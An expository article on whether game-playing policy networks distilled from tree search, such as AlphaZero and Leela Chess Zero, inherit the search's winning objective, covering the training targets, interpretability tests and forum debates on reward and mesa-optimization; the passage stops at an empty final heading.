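# Whether policies distilled from search inherit the objective of the search

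## What is a policy distilled from search?

A policy distilled from search is a neural network that chooses moves in a single pass, after training on moves recommended by a slower search through possible continuations. The best-known examples play chess and Go, and they choose moves without the hundreds of trial continuations that the original search needed. It is not obvious how much of the search's objective they learn along with its moves.

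A chess position shows the idea. White has a king on g1, a queen on c4, a knight on h6 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on h8, a queen on b2, a rook on f8 and pawns on g7 and h7. It is White's move. Black is slightly ahead in material and threatens to take the knight, but White can win by giving up the queen. The queen moves to g8 with check. The king cannot capture it because the knight guards that square, so the rook must. The knight then moves to f7 and gives checkmate, because Black's own rook and pawns block the king's escape.

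A program that only counted pieces would reject the queen move. A search finds it by looking three half-moves ahead and reaching a position that is a win under the rules of chess. In distillation, an engineer trains a network to reproduce the search's choices in this position and millions of others. The trained network gives the queen move a high probability without examining any continuations. It would play the same move whether it had learned something about why the sacrifice is good, which is that it wins the game, or had learned only to associate cornered kings like this one with queen moves like this one, and either may be the case.

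Some terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards. A *policy* is a rule, here a neural network, that gives each available action a probability in a given situation. The *objective* is the quantity that a search or training process works to maximize, such as the chance of winning. The *return* is the total reward from a given point to the end of an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) writes it as the sum of γᵗ·rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Chess has one reward, at the end, so the return is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The *value* of a position is the expected return from it, given how the players continue, and an *action value*, or Q-value, is the expected return after a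 particular move. In the position above, the queen move has an action value of +1 for White.

### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, is the standard example. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with no human games and no knowledge of the games beyond their rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presents it as a generalization of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero's search in more detail.

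Each program uses one network with two outputs. Given a position s, the network returns a pair (p, v), where p lists a probability for each move and v is a number that estimates the final result z. Most of the computation takes place in a shared body, which has 39 or 79 layers in AlphaGo Zero. The body feeds a two-layer policy head, which produces p, and a three-layer value head, which produces v.

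Training starts from random weights and repeats a loop. The program plays against itself, and in each position it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Every move a in a tree position s carries a prior P(s,a), which is the probability that the network gave it, a visit count N(s,a), and the average result Q(s,a) of the visits so far, which starts at zero. Each trial continuation, or simulation, begins at the current position (the root) and at every step follows the move with the largest

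Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

The sum runs over all moves b in the position, and the constant c sets how strongly the search explores. A move scores well if its results have been good. It also gets a bonus for having a high prior, but the bonus shrinks as the search visits the move more often.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose that only two moves matter in the chess position, a knight retreat to g4 with a prior of 0.96 and the queen sacrifice with a prior of 0.04. Let c be 1, and let every visit to the retreat return −0.3. After four visits to the retreat and none to the sacrifice, the retreat scores −0.3 + 0.96 · 2/5 = 0.084 and the sacrifice scores 0 + 0.04 · 2/1 = 0.080, so the fifth simulation chooses the retreat again. The scores are then 0.058 and 0.089, so the sixth simulation tries the sacrifice.

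When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The move probabilities become the priors for that position, and the search passes v back up the path, adding one visit to each move and including v in that move's average, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves. The first visit to the sacrifice may well return a low value, since White is about to lose the queen. Later visits continue through Black's only legal reply and reach the knight's checkmate, where the search uses the actual result of the game instead of the network's estimate. Each further visit along this line adds another +1 to the average, and the search soon spends most of its simulations on the sacrifice.

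Such shifts occur in real games too. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) illustrates AlphaZero's search in a position from a match game against the chess engine Stockfish, with snapshots from a hundred simulations up to a million. The search considered pushing a pawn to c6 but ended up pushing another to d5.

In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move. Dividing each move's visit count at the root by the total gives a probability distribution π over the moves. If the sacrifice received 700 of the 800 visits, its probability in π is 0.875. The program draws its move from π. When the game ends, the program adds each position to the training data, with π as the policy target and the game's result z as the value target. The program also mixes random noise into the priors at the root so that the search can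 reach moves to which the network assigns very low probability. In AlphaGo Zero, the noise made up a quarter of the prior.

The updated network supplies the priors and values for the next round of searches, and the loop repeats. It makes progress because the search usually selects stronger moves than the network's raw probabilities do. When the search does not, the network has little to learn. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that searches that use little compute and mostly repeat the network's priors can yield many positions but little new policy information. Even after long training, the network does not absorb everything that search adds. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the full AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 and its network alone, playing its most probable move, a rating of 3,055. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four.

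### The training loss

Gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce the quantity

(z − v)² − π·log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. The second is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when p equals π. In the example, a network that gives the sacrifice 0.04 and the retreat 0.96 has a cross-entropy of 2.82 against a target of 0.875 and 0.125. A perfect match brings it down to 0.38 and no further, because the target itself spreads over two moves.

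Neither z nor v appears in the second term. The policy head is trained on a distribution over moves, and it gets information about how good those moves are only through the search that produced the distribution. The visit counts do reflect action values, and Grill and colleagues make this relationship exact.

The loss function also does not require the policy and value heads to agree. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* that it rewards accurate moves and accurate values separately. They trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to check every legal position, and found cases in which the policy head picked the winning move while the value head predicted defeat.

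The policy and value heads are still connected indirectly in two ways. First, the value head's estimates steer the search, and the search's visit counts later train the policy head. Second, the heads share a body. When Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared shared and separate networks, sharing slightly lowered the accuracy of move prediction but reduced the value error and raised playing strength by around 600 Elo. They attributed this partly to more efficient computation, but more to a common representation that supports both uses. A common representation makes it easier for information about winning to reach the policy head, but does not make the policy head depend on that information.

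Distillation also works outside the loop. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a new network of 191 million parameters on a fixed set of games that an existing network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, had played with search. The new network reached 2374 Elo in a pool of chess programs when it chose moves by its policy head alone, in one pass. It reached 2466 when it instead ran once for each legal move and chose the one that led to the best value estimate.

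It is unsettled how strong a rating of 2374 is in human terms. Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, report that the network beat a human player rated above 2100 by five games to none. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" because the networks' ratings depend heavily on the pool of opponents and nobody has tested them at classical time controls. Their own measurements are more informative about what the single pass can do. They gave the network positions with a forced mate and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move the network played preserved the mate.

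| Length of the forced mate | Solved in single passes, without search |
|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% |

The queen sacrifice above is a mate in two, well inside the range where the network rarely fails.

### Actors and critics

Many reinforcement learning systems train a policy without tree search. In actor-critic methods, one network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates returns and guides the actor's training. The two are often heads on a shared body, as in AlphaZero. As in distillation from search, estimates of outcomes are used to train the policy. Miłosz and colleagues allow a direct comparison because they continued training the finished Leela network with an actor-critic method. The network played against itself without search, and the value head scored the positions before and after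 each move on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. If the mover's score rose, for example from 0.5 to 0.7, the move had turned out better than expected, and training made it more probable. About two thousand such training steps, with an added penalty that kept the policy close to the original network's, raised accuracy on mates in four from 77 to 81 percent. The actor had no finished search to copy. AlphaZero's policy head is trained on a distribution over the moves in a position, including moves the program did not play, whereas the actor in this experiment received one number, about the one move it had tried. Other actor-critic algorithms use the critic's estimate differently to train the actor.

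### Probes, patching and ablation

The two networks imagined at the start both play the queen to g8, so researchers cannot tell from the moves which one has a trace of the reason for the sacrifice. They therefore also study a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read information from the network's activations, such as whether White is winning. If the probe is accurate on positions it was not trained on, the activations contain that information in a form that a simple model can extract. This does not show whether the network uses the information to choose a move.

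Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. A researcher runs the network on the position above and on a nearly identical position in which a black bishop on e8 guards f7, so the sacrifice fails. The researcher then copies some activations from the second run into the first. If the probability of the queen move drops, the output depends on what those activations carry.

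Ablation removes part of a network, or sets its activations to zero, and measures what changes. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) applied both patching and ablation to a Leela network. One test zeroed a single entry in the network's attention, the mechanism by which the computation for one square draws on another, and this had an outsized effect on the odds of the correct move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann and colleagues, 2025) describes and repeats this test. Such a large effect is good evidence that the move depended on the missing part, but ablation can also push a network into states that never arise in ordinary play, which may cause some of the damage.

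## What would it mean for the policy to inherit the search's objective?

"Inherit" can mean at least three things here. They are easy to run together because a well-trained network might satisfy all of them.

A policy inherits the objective *behaviourally* if it picks the moves that the objective favours. In the queen-sacrifice position, that means playing the queen to g8. The claim has to specify a set of positions, because a network can choose well in the kind of position that self-play produces and badly in positions that never arise there.

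The policy inherits the objective *informationally* if a researcher can read the value of a position, or the likely result, from the network's activations. The network's input is the chess position, which already determines the result under perfect play. A sufficiently powerful probe could therefore compute the value even from the activations of a useless network, as long as they preserved the position. The claim is meaningful only if the probe is simple and does better than the same probe on either the raw board or an untrained network's activations.

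*Causal* inheritance requires that this information guide the choice, so that changing it alone changes the move in the corresponding way. Suppose the activations mark the queen sacrifice as winning. If a researcher replaces that pattern with the pattern for a losing move, the network should shift probability from the sacrifice to the knight retreat. Any other change would not count, since almost any damage to a network changes its output. The information also has to distinguish between moves. If the retreat is worth −0.3 and the sacrifice +1, lowering both by 0.5 leaves the sacrifice 1.3 ahead, so a player who maximizes the expected result would have no reason to switch. A probe that detects only that White is winning has therefore identified information related to the objective, but not information that could decide between two moves.

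Work on Othello shows how researchers can establish the informational and causal claims separately. *Emergent World Representations* trained a variant of GPT to predict legal Othello moves without giving it the rules. The paper first found a representation of the board in the network's activations, then showed that intervening on that representation could control the network's output. Both results concern the state of the board. The network learned to predict legal moves, not good ones, so the experiment does not test whether a network represents winning.

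A network that causally inherits the search's objective, choosing moves by comparing estimates of the game's result, can still play badly if those estimates are poor.

### A table of perfect moves

Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 legal positions, including finished games. An engineer could solve the game, write one best move beside each unfinished position, and delete everything else. The resulting table plays perfectly, so it inherits the objective behaviourally in every position.

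The table does not record why its moves are good. When X is to move and holds the top-left and top-middle squares, and O holds the centre and bottom-middle, the table lists top-right, which wins at once. If the Xs and Os are swapped and X is still to move, the table lists top-right again, but this time because X has to block, and the game is a draw with best play. The two entries are identical although the values of the positions are +1 and 0, so anyone who wants the values has to solve the game again.

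A causal test would find no objective in the table, because editing an entry changes the move in that position and nowhere else. Suppose a second program stores the value of every position and always moves to the best one available. With the same rule for breaking ties, it plays the same games as the table. But if the engineer changes one stored value from a win to a loss, the second program begins to avoid that position from every position that leads to it, whenever it has a better move. Records of the two programs' earlier games would not have revealed this difference.

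One forum commenter made a similar point with a modified version of Othello in which the player can press a button marked "win" on the first turn. The best policy presses the button, and an agent could be trained to do so every time without learning anything about Othello.

Chess has far too many positions for a table, so a chess network has to compress, and compression may push it towards representing outcomes.

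### Reward, winning and AlphaZero

Much of the argument about what AlphaZero pursues took place in comments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two sites where people discuss AI safety. It goes back to Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and also reliably prefers reward without the task (in his example, eating pizza) to the task without reward. This definition is behavioural, since an agent could meet it without representing reward internally or searching for it. It depends on what the agent prefers when it can get the reward or do the task, but not both.

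In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from rewards and do not plan with a model of the environment. This excludes AlphaZero, which plans using the rules of the game. When Turner returned to the theme in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), a commenter mocked the exception for planning, implying that an advanced system would plan.

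Turner replied in the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that reward is not the optimization target in AlphaZero either. Turner argues that a system whose search relies on a learned evaluator, such as AlphaZero's value head, need not optimize the reward signal or "care" about it, and might instead pursue "some historical reinforcement correlate, like winning or capturing pieces". Turner would accept that reward is the optimization target in a system whose optimization came mostly from tree search on the reward itself.

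The commenter replied that Monte Carlo tree search is optimal in the limit. With enough simulations, the tree grows to include the whole game, every line of play ends in a true result, and errors in the network's estimates no longer affect the outcome of the search. The network is then only a cache, which saves the search from repeating work but does not change what it computes. The commenter also noted that Go programs using tree search would give up territory when ahead to make the win safer, and would take large risks when behind. The search passed back only wins and losses, not the margin, and it dropped rules of thumb such as counting captures wherever they failed.

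AlphaZero's selection rule supports the claim about the limit. A neglected move's exploration bonus keeps growing, so any move with a prior above zero eventually gets another visit. But AlphaZero ran only 800 simulations per move in training, which is far from the limit. A chess position has around 35 legal moves, which makes about 1.5 million continuations of four half-moves. In most middlegame positions, the search's result therefore depends heavily on the learned estimates. If those estimates overvalued winning pieces, a search of that size would also favor winning pieces, unless it happened to reach the refutation. Training works against such errors because the value head learns from actual game results, but only in the kinds of position that self-play visits.

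The commenter and Turner also mean different things by reward. In the commenter's Go examples, programs play for a win rather than a larger margin. Turner's list counts winning among the correlates, distinct from the number that the training code feeds into the update. In ordinary chess the two always coincide, because the code returns +1 exactly when the program wins. They would differ if a fault in the scoring code ended the game and awarded a win to any player whose king reached a1. A search running on the faulty code would steer for a1 as soon as the square came within reach, with no retraining, which supports the commenter's account of network plus search. The policy network alone would go on playing normal chess because it learned from the old targets, which fits what Turner wrote about the trained parts.

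The commenter and Turner disagree less than their tone suggests. The commenter is mostly describing the combined program, given enough time, while Turner is mostly describing what its learned components pursue. They still disagree about how much of AlphaZero's skill comes from searching during play, and AlphaGo Zero's ratings can support either answer. Removing the search lowered the program's rating by more than 2,000 Elo points, but the bare network was still nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui with search.

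Another comment in the same thread draws a more useful distinction between direct optimization, in which a system works out which action scores best each time it chooses, and amortized optimization, in which training has built up heuristics that tend to score well. Programs like AlphaGo use direct optimization in the search and amortized optimization in the network. A purely amortized policy maximizes reward only in the sense that a language model minimizes prediction error. Training reduced the error, but the model does not reason about it.

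For a distilled policy, the cache comparison therefore counts against the commenter's conclusion. A cache that holds only recommended moves is like the tic-tac-toe table in that it preserves the search's behaviour on the positions it covers and gives no assurance about anything else. A policy network also has to produce moves in positions that no search examined, where it has to generalize because it has no stored answer.

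*Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer*, a forum post about the original AlphaGo, gives a blunt version of the amortized reading by calling the policy network an "adaptation executor". In evolutionary psychology, this means an organism that follows habits that once helped its ancestors reproduce, without aiming at reproduction. The label suits that network, which learned from the games of human experts, but carries over less easily to AlphaZero, whose policy learned from a search for wins. A reply to the post adds that the policy in AlphaGo's successors learns which moves are worth examining closely, which is not quite the same as learning which moves are likely to win.

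### Search inside the network

Another objection to Turner's essay was that even a model-free method might train a network that plans internally, rather than one that relies on amortized heuristics. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the standard term for such a network, *mesa-optimizer*. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective that the system explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer is a learned model that is itself an optimizer, produced by another optimizer, such as gradient descent, that was searching for a model that does well on a task. Its objective, the mesa-objective, may differ from the one used to train it.

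AlphaZero's tree search is not a mesa-optimizer, because programmers wrote it. The policy network would be one if it ran its own search within a single forward pass. Being a mesa-optimizer is neither necessary nor sufficient for inheriting the objective causally. A network could search internally for ways to win material, which would make it a mesa-optimizer with a different objective from the tree search's. A network could also inherit the objective without searching, by choosing moves partly based on an internal estimate of how each plan tends to turn out.

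Some forum participants doubt that AlphaGo-style training would produce an inner search. One argued that there is no incentive for it because the program already has a search outside the network. The same participant suspected that the network's architecture couldn't handle such a complicated task anyway, but admitted that this was no proof. The argument about incentives looks weak because training rewards the policy head for matching the outer search's visit counts, not for the strength of the whole program. Looking ahead would help the network match those counts. In the queen-sacrifice position, for example, a network that somehow computed the mate would come close to matching them.

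The doubt about capacity is more serious, and *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) develops a general form of it. Hubinger and colleagues had argued that training tends to favour compact policies, and that a search procedure plus an objective is a compact way to encode complicated behaviour. The post replies that compactness is the wrong measure, because a network can do only a fixed amount of computation (in the post's example, 50 serial steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each). Computation used to compare candidates is unavailable for better heuristics. A short program that searches may therefore perform worse than a long set of rules that uses the same amount of computation.

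The post's argument has two limits that matter for games. Search may still be useful in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. The argument also covers only search, which the post defines as evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best. It does not rule out a network that represents outcomes and acts on them, as a thermostat does when it compares the actual temperature with the desired one. Even if the post is right, a policy could still inherit the objective causally.

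In the comments on *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, its author applied the argument to game programs and was less sure about AlphaZero's policy network than about the rest. The author expected that the network was not searching, but wondered whether it "might have similar mis-generalization properties" because it learned to imitate the outcome of a search. Another commenter replied that the network "definitely performs search" and was probably the clearest example among current systems. The two soon agreed that they were using "search" differently. For the author, it had come to mean behaving as if comparing many candidates, especially in unfamiliar situations.

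The author's suggestion could easily come true through ordinary imitation. If the training search regularly misjudged some type of position, its visit counts would include the mistake and the policy would copy it. The suggestion is interesting only in the harder case, where the policy also makes the search's mistakes in kinds of position that did not occur in training, because copied moves alone would not explain those mistakes.

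### What the views predict

The views are easier to compare as forecasts.

| View | Experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The network is a cache of the search | Give the full program more simulations in positions that it misplays | The errors shrink and, with enough simulations, disappear |
| The trained parts may pursue a correlate of reward | Choose positions in which winning conflicts with something that usually went with it in training, such as having more pieces | The network may follow the correlate, and so may a short search that relies on it |
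| The network contains no search | Alter activations that appear to encode a later move in the line | The choice of the present move does not shift in the matching way |
| The policy misgeneralizes as a search would | Compare its errors in unfamiliar positions with those of the full search | The errors coincide more often than those of an equally strong policy trained without search |

The cache view's clearest prediction is about the program with the search attached. For the network alone, it predicts agreement with the search on familiar positions, as every other view does. Turner's view is hard to refute with a single experiment because it does not specify which correlate of winning the network has learned to pursue. A network that chose winning over material in one test might still choose, say, a safer king over winning in another.

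The view that the network does no internal search is the most open to refutation, and the ablation results of Jenner and colleagues on a Leela network already count against its strongest form. But a network that looks several moves ahead could still be aiming to win pieces rather than the game. To find out whether it aims to win the game, researchers would have to alter its internal representation of the result and check that its move changes to match, or change the goal and see whether the policy adapts without retraining. A policy that had only learned to reproduce the search's recommendations would keep playing the old moves after the goal changed.

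## What do the training targets contain besides the chosen move?

AlphaZero's policy target gives every legal move a share of the visits, whereas a table like the one for tic-tac-toe stores a single move for each position. The shares depend partly on how well each move did in the search. Among the moves not chosen, one with 40 percent of the visits has usually done better than one with 1 percent. The policy head might therefore learn something about the values of moves, even though no value appears in its part of the loss. How much it could learn depends on how the search turns values into visits, which *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* works out.

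### From values to visits

At the root, every simulation follows the move with the largest selection score,

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q, P and c are as in the AlphaZero loop, N(a) counts the visits to move a, and N is the total at the root. Let K be the number of legal moves, and define a move's visit share as

π(a) = (1 + N(a)) / (K + N).

This is AlphaZero's policy target with one extra visit for each move, which Grill and colleagues add to avoid dividing by zero. In terms of the share, the selection score becomes

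Q(a) + λ · P(a) / π(a), where λ = c · √N / (K + N).

A visit to a move raises its share and lowers its bonus, while the bonuses of the other moves grow slightly. Since the search always visits the move with the highest score, the scores draw together. Suppose that they all reach a common level α. Solving for the share gives

π(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a)).

The number α makes the shares add up to 1, and it is always above the highest Q. A move gets a large share if its prior is high or if its Q is close to α.

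The same formula solves an optimization problem. Among all probability distributions π over the moves, it picks out the one that maximizes

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(P, π).

The first term is the expected search value of a move drawn from π. The second is a penalty for moving away from the prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Here it equals Σ P(a) · log(P(a)/π(a)), which is zero when π equals the prior and grows without limit as π approaches zero on a move with nonzero prior probability. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one move to another cannot increase the objective, so the derivative with respect to π(a) must be the same for every move. That derivative is Q(a) + λ · P(a)/π(a), which is the selection score. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and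 Howard, 2026) uses this derivation and describes the solution as the policy that makes all the scores equal.

A search adds whole visits one at a time, so it can only approximate the exact solution. Grill and colleagues prove that each simulation goes to the move where one more visit raises the objective fastest, and that this move's share never exceeds its share in the exact solution. If the exact solution stayed fixed while the search ran, no move's share would be off by more than (K − 1)/(K + N), where K is the number of legal moves and N is the number of simulations. For a chess position with 35 legal moves and 800 simulations, that is about 0.04.

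The factor λ sets how strongly the penalty keeps the target near the prior. For large N it is close to c/√N, so quadrupling the simulations halves it. With few simulations the penalty dominates and the target stays near the prior, which is why short searches teach the policy little. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how KataGo, an open-source Go program, dealt with this. It used a quick search for most of its training moves and recorded policy targets only from the quarter of turns that got a full search, which ran 600 simulations at first and 1,000 later.

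### A worked example

Take a position with three moves. Their priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their search values are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40, and λ is 0.1. The shares add up to 1 when α is about 0.651:

- move A: 0.1 · 0.5 / (0.651 − 0.50) ≈ 0.331
- move B: 0.1 · 0.3 / (0.651 − 0.60) ≈ 0.589
- move C: 0.1 · 0.2 / (0.651 − 0.40) ≈ 0.080

With c equal to 1, this λ corresponds to 94 simulations. If the values stayed fixed throughout, the selection rule would give A 31 visits, B 56 and C 7. As fractions of 94, these are 0.33, 0.60 and 0.07, which are already close to the formula's results.

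Move B's value is only modestly higher, but its share nearly doubles, from 0.3 to 0.589. Move A has a lower value than B but still gets a third of the visits, mostly because its prior was high.

Anyone who knows the prior and λ can recover the differences in value between moves from the target. Rearranging the formula gives Q(a) = α − λ · P(a)/π(a), so the difference in value between two moves is λ times the difference between their ratios of prior to target. The ratios here are about 1.51 for A, 0.51 for B and 2.51 for C. With λ = 0.1, B is better than A by 0.10, and A is better than C by 0.10, which matches the original values.

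Suppose someone has only the target and assumes a uniform prior of one third for each move. The ratios become 1.01, 0.57 and 4.18, and the same calculation puts B ahead of A by about 0.04 and A ahead of C by about 0.32. Both sets of values fit the target perfectly, so the target alone does not determine the values. Both sets also rank the moves in the same order, but with a prior of 0.331, 0.589 and 0.080, the same target would imply that all three moves were equally good.

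### What the target leaves out

Even when the prior and λ are known, only differences in value can be recovered from the target. If the three values were −0.50, −0.40 and −0.60 instead, α would drop by 1 and the target would not change. A player who is comfortably winning and one who is badly losing can therefore have identical policy targets. The network has to learn the level of the values, which a value head estimates, in some other way, such as through the value target and the shared body.

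The size of the differences is uncertain too. An error in λ scales them all by the same factor. Grill and colleagues also rescale the values before each selection, so that the lowest value in the search tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A recovered difference of 0.10 is then a tenth of the range of values in the tree. If those values ran from −0.2 to 0.2, the real difference would be 0.04.

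Some programs change the shares again after the search. The general form in the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises each visit count to the power 1/τ before normalizing, where τ is a temperature that often falls during training. A temperature of 0.5 squares the counts and changes the example's target to 0.237, 0.749 and 0.014. Someone who ignored the temperature would recover gaps of 0.17 and 1.25, when both true gaps are 0.10.

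*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) points out that the policy target is available as soon as the search ends, before the game has a result. The differences in value that can be recovered from the target are therefore differences between the search's estimates, including any errors that come from the value head.

Training inside the AlphaZero loop provides more information than a list of targets alone, because the prior was the network's own output, apart from the noise at the root and a few updates since. Gradient descent moves the network's output from the prior towards the target. According to the formula, the target exceeds the prior exactly when Q(a) is greater than α − λ, which is 0.551 in the example, so training raises the probability of B and lowers the other two. Each update therefore contains information about which moves beat the threshold,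 and the size of the change reflects by how much. A new network that learns from stored games, like the one that Monroe and colleagues trained on Leela's games, starts with random weights. Its output is not the prior behind those targets, so the comparison is lost unless somebody stored both the priors and the targets.

Recovering the differences between action values would still leave a further step, since whether values determine a reward is a separate question.

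### Long searches and long training

The amount of information in the target also changes with the length of the search. The table shows the solution to the example for different numbers of simulations, with c = 1.

| Simulations | λ | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.243 | 0.446 | 0.423 | 0.131 |
| 94 | 0.100 | 0.331 | 0.589 | 0.080 |
| 800 | 0.035 | 0.156 | 0.811 | 0.033 |
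| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.994 | 0.001 |

As λ approaches zero, the target concentrates on the best move, though the weaker moves never disappear entirely. Frankston and Howard give the example of two slot machines that pay +1 or −1, one with a 60 percent chance of winning and the other with a 40 percent chance. The search keeps trying the worse machine, but its share of the visits shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. In the three-move example, A still gets about 5,000 of the million visits. In principle, those visits preserve the gap in value. In training, though, a network that gave A a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.005 would have almost the same cross-entropy loss. A very long search thus produces targets that convey almost as little beyond the best move as the entries in the tic-tac-toe table.

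Long training leads to a different limit. If the target equals the prior, the formula requires α − Q(a) = λ for every move with a nonzero prior, so all those moves have the same value. Wu notes the converse, that visits are roughly proportional to the prior when values are equal. Two equally good moves with priors of 0.9 and 0.1 will therefore keep those shares over repeated rounds of training, even though the difference is an accident of the network's history.

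Between these limits, the effects of repeated rounds accumulate. Suppose the network matches the example's target perfectly and its output becomes the prior for the next search, with the same values and λ. Move B's probability rises from 0.300 to 0.589, then to 0.782 and then to 0.889, while its advantage over A stays at 0.10. A fully trained network can therefore give a move a high probability because of a large advantage or because of a small one that persisted over many rounds. This makes it risky to use a policy's probabilities to measure how much better one move is than another.

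### Targets computed from the values

Visit counts record the search results indirectly. Grill and colleagues list several weaknesses that matter when simulations are few. A late discovery needs many more visits before the counts reflect it, a small number of visits can produce only a few different proportions, and a move the search never tried cannot improve. They replaced the counts with the exact solution, computed from the search values, and tested the change in the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*. With 5 simulations per move, most of the gain in score came from using the exact solution as the training target, but with 50, changing the target made no noticeable difference, as the theory predicts.

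Frankston and Howard go further and stop using visits as a measure of quality. Their search allocates simulations in proportion to the prior, then works back up the tree, computing the exact solution at each position from the values below it. In Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello, the resulting networks matched those from an ordinary AlphaZero search after roughly a third of the training time. Most of the saving came from faster computation, but the result shows that a policy can learn well from targets in which visit counts don't measure a move's quality.

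A small search can also produce a target that is worse than the prior. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the same priors as above, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but with values of 0, 0 and 1. A player who draws moves from the prior scores 0.2 on average. A search that uses its two simulations on the two most probable moves finds that both are worth 0, so a player who chooses between them scores 0. A network trained on those two visits would learn to avoid the only good move.

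Their remedy has two parts. The search samples the moves to examine at random according to the prior, without repeats, by adding noise from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithms of the probabilities and taking the highest totals. After the search, the policy target is

softmax(logits + σ(completed Q)).

The logits are the network's raw scores for the moves, which equal the logarithms of the priors P(a) up to an additive constant. Softmax exponentiates its inputs and rescales the results to add up to 1, so the target is proportional to P(a) · exp(σ(Q(a))). The function σ increases with Q and sets how much the values affect the target. "Completed" means that each move the search did not visit is given an estimate of the policy's average value in place of its own. Danihelka and colleagues prove that this target is at least as good as the prior if the values are correct.

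In the three-move example, letting σ multiply the values by 10 gives a target of 0.360, 0.587 and 0.053, close to the earlier one. Working backwards from the target to the values is simpler here, because the logarithm of the ratio of target to prior equals σ(Q(a)) plus a constant, but it still requires the prior and the scale. Danihelka and colleagues recommend a much larger scale. They multiply the values by 50 plus the number of visits to the most visited move, so by at least 51. Even after the smallest possible search, move B would then receive 99 percent of the target. At that scale, the other moves keep much probability only if their values are within a few hundredths of the best move's.

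The completed values can also mislead. In the example, the policy's average value is 0.51. If the search never visited C, the target would use this average for C instead of 0.40, which would put C above A. With the milder scale of 10, C's share of the target would be 0.144 instead of 0.053. Anyone who calculated backwards from the target would find a value for C even though the search had never examined it. With two simulations in a game of Go on the full board, 360 of the 362 possible actions are unvisited in this way.

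MuZero is a successor of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. On a small Go board, it failed to learn with 16 simulations or fewer, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with 2. With 400 simulations, the Gumbel versions performed at least about as well as the originals in chess and full-size Go.

Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, add the reliability of each value. Their target is proportional to P(a) · exp(A(a)/η(a)), where A(a) is the move's estimated advantage, meaning its value minus the policy's average value. The divisor is

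η(a) = β · (τ² + σ²(a)) / τ².

Here σ²(a) is the variance of the estimate's error, which they take to be inversely proportional to the move's visits. The constant τ² describes how much advantages typically vary, and β sets the overall strength of the pull towards the prior. (These τ and σ are unrelated to the temperature and the scaling function above.) If the error variance equals τ², the estimated advantage is halved. An uncertain advantage of 0.2 then raises a move exactly as much as a certain advantage of 0.1, and a network trained only on the target cannot distinguish the two cases.

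On the small Go board, this target led to an average rating 108 Elo higher than Gumbel AlphaZero's. The lead grew to 277 Elo when Oren and colleagues added an output that predicts a separate value for each move, which gives unvisited moves a better estimate than the shared stand-in. The same output made the original Gumbel version weaker, presumably because that version didn't account for the new predictions being less reliable. The target that works better for training is thus harder to read values from, since it mixes a move's estimated value with the certainty of that estimate.

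At the other extreme, a target can consist of the chosen move alone, with no information about the alternatives. Danihelka and colleagues tested a loss with this kind of target and thought it would be enough for many applications. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a distribution based on the search values, but in tasks with many action dimensions, such as making a simulated four-legged robot walk, it also trains on the single recommended action. This helps the policy commit to good actions early.

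### Exploration in the targets

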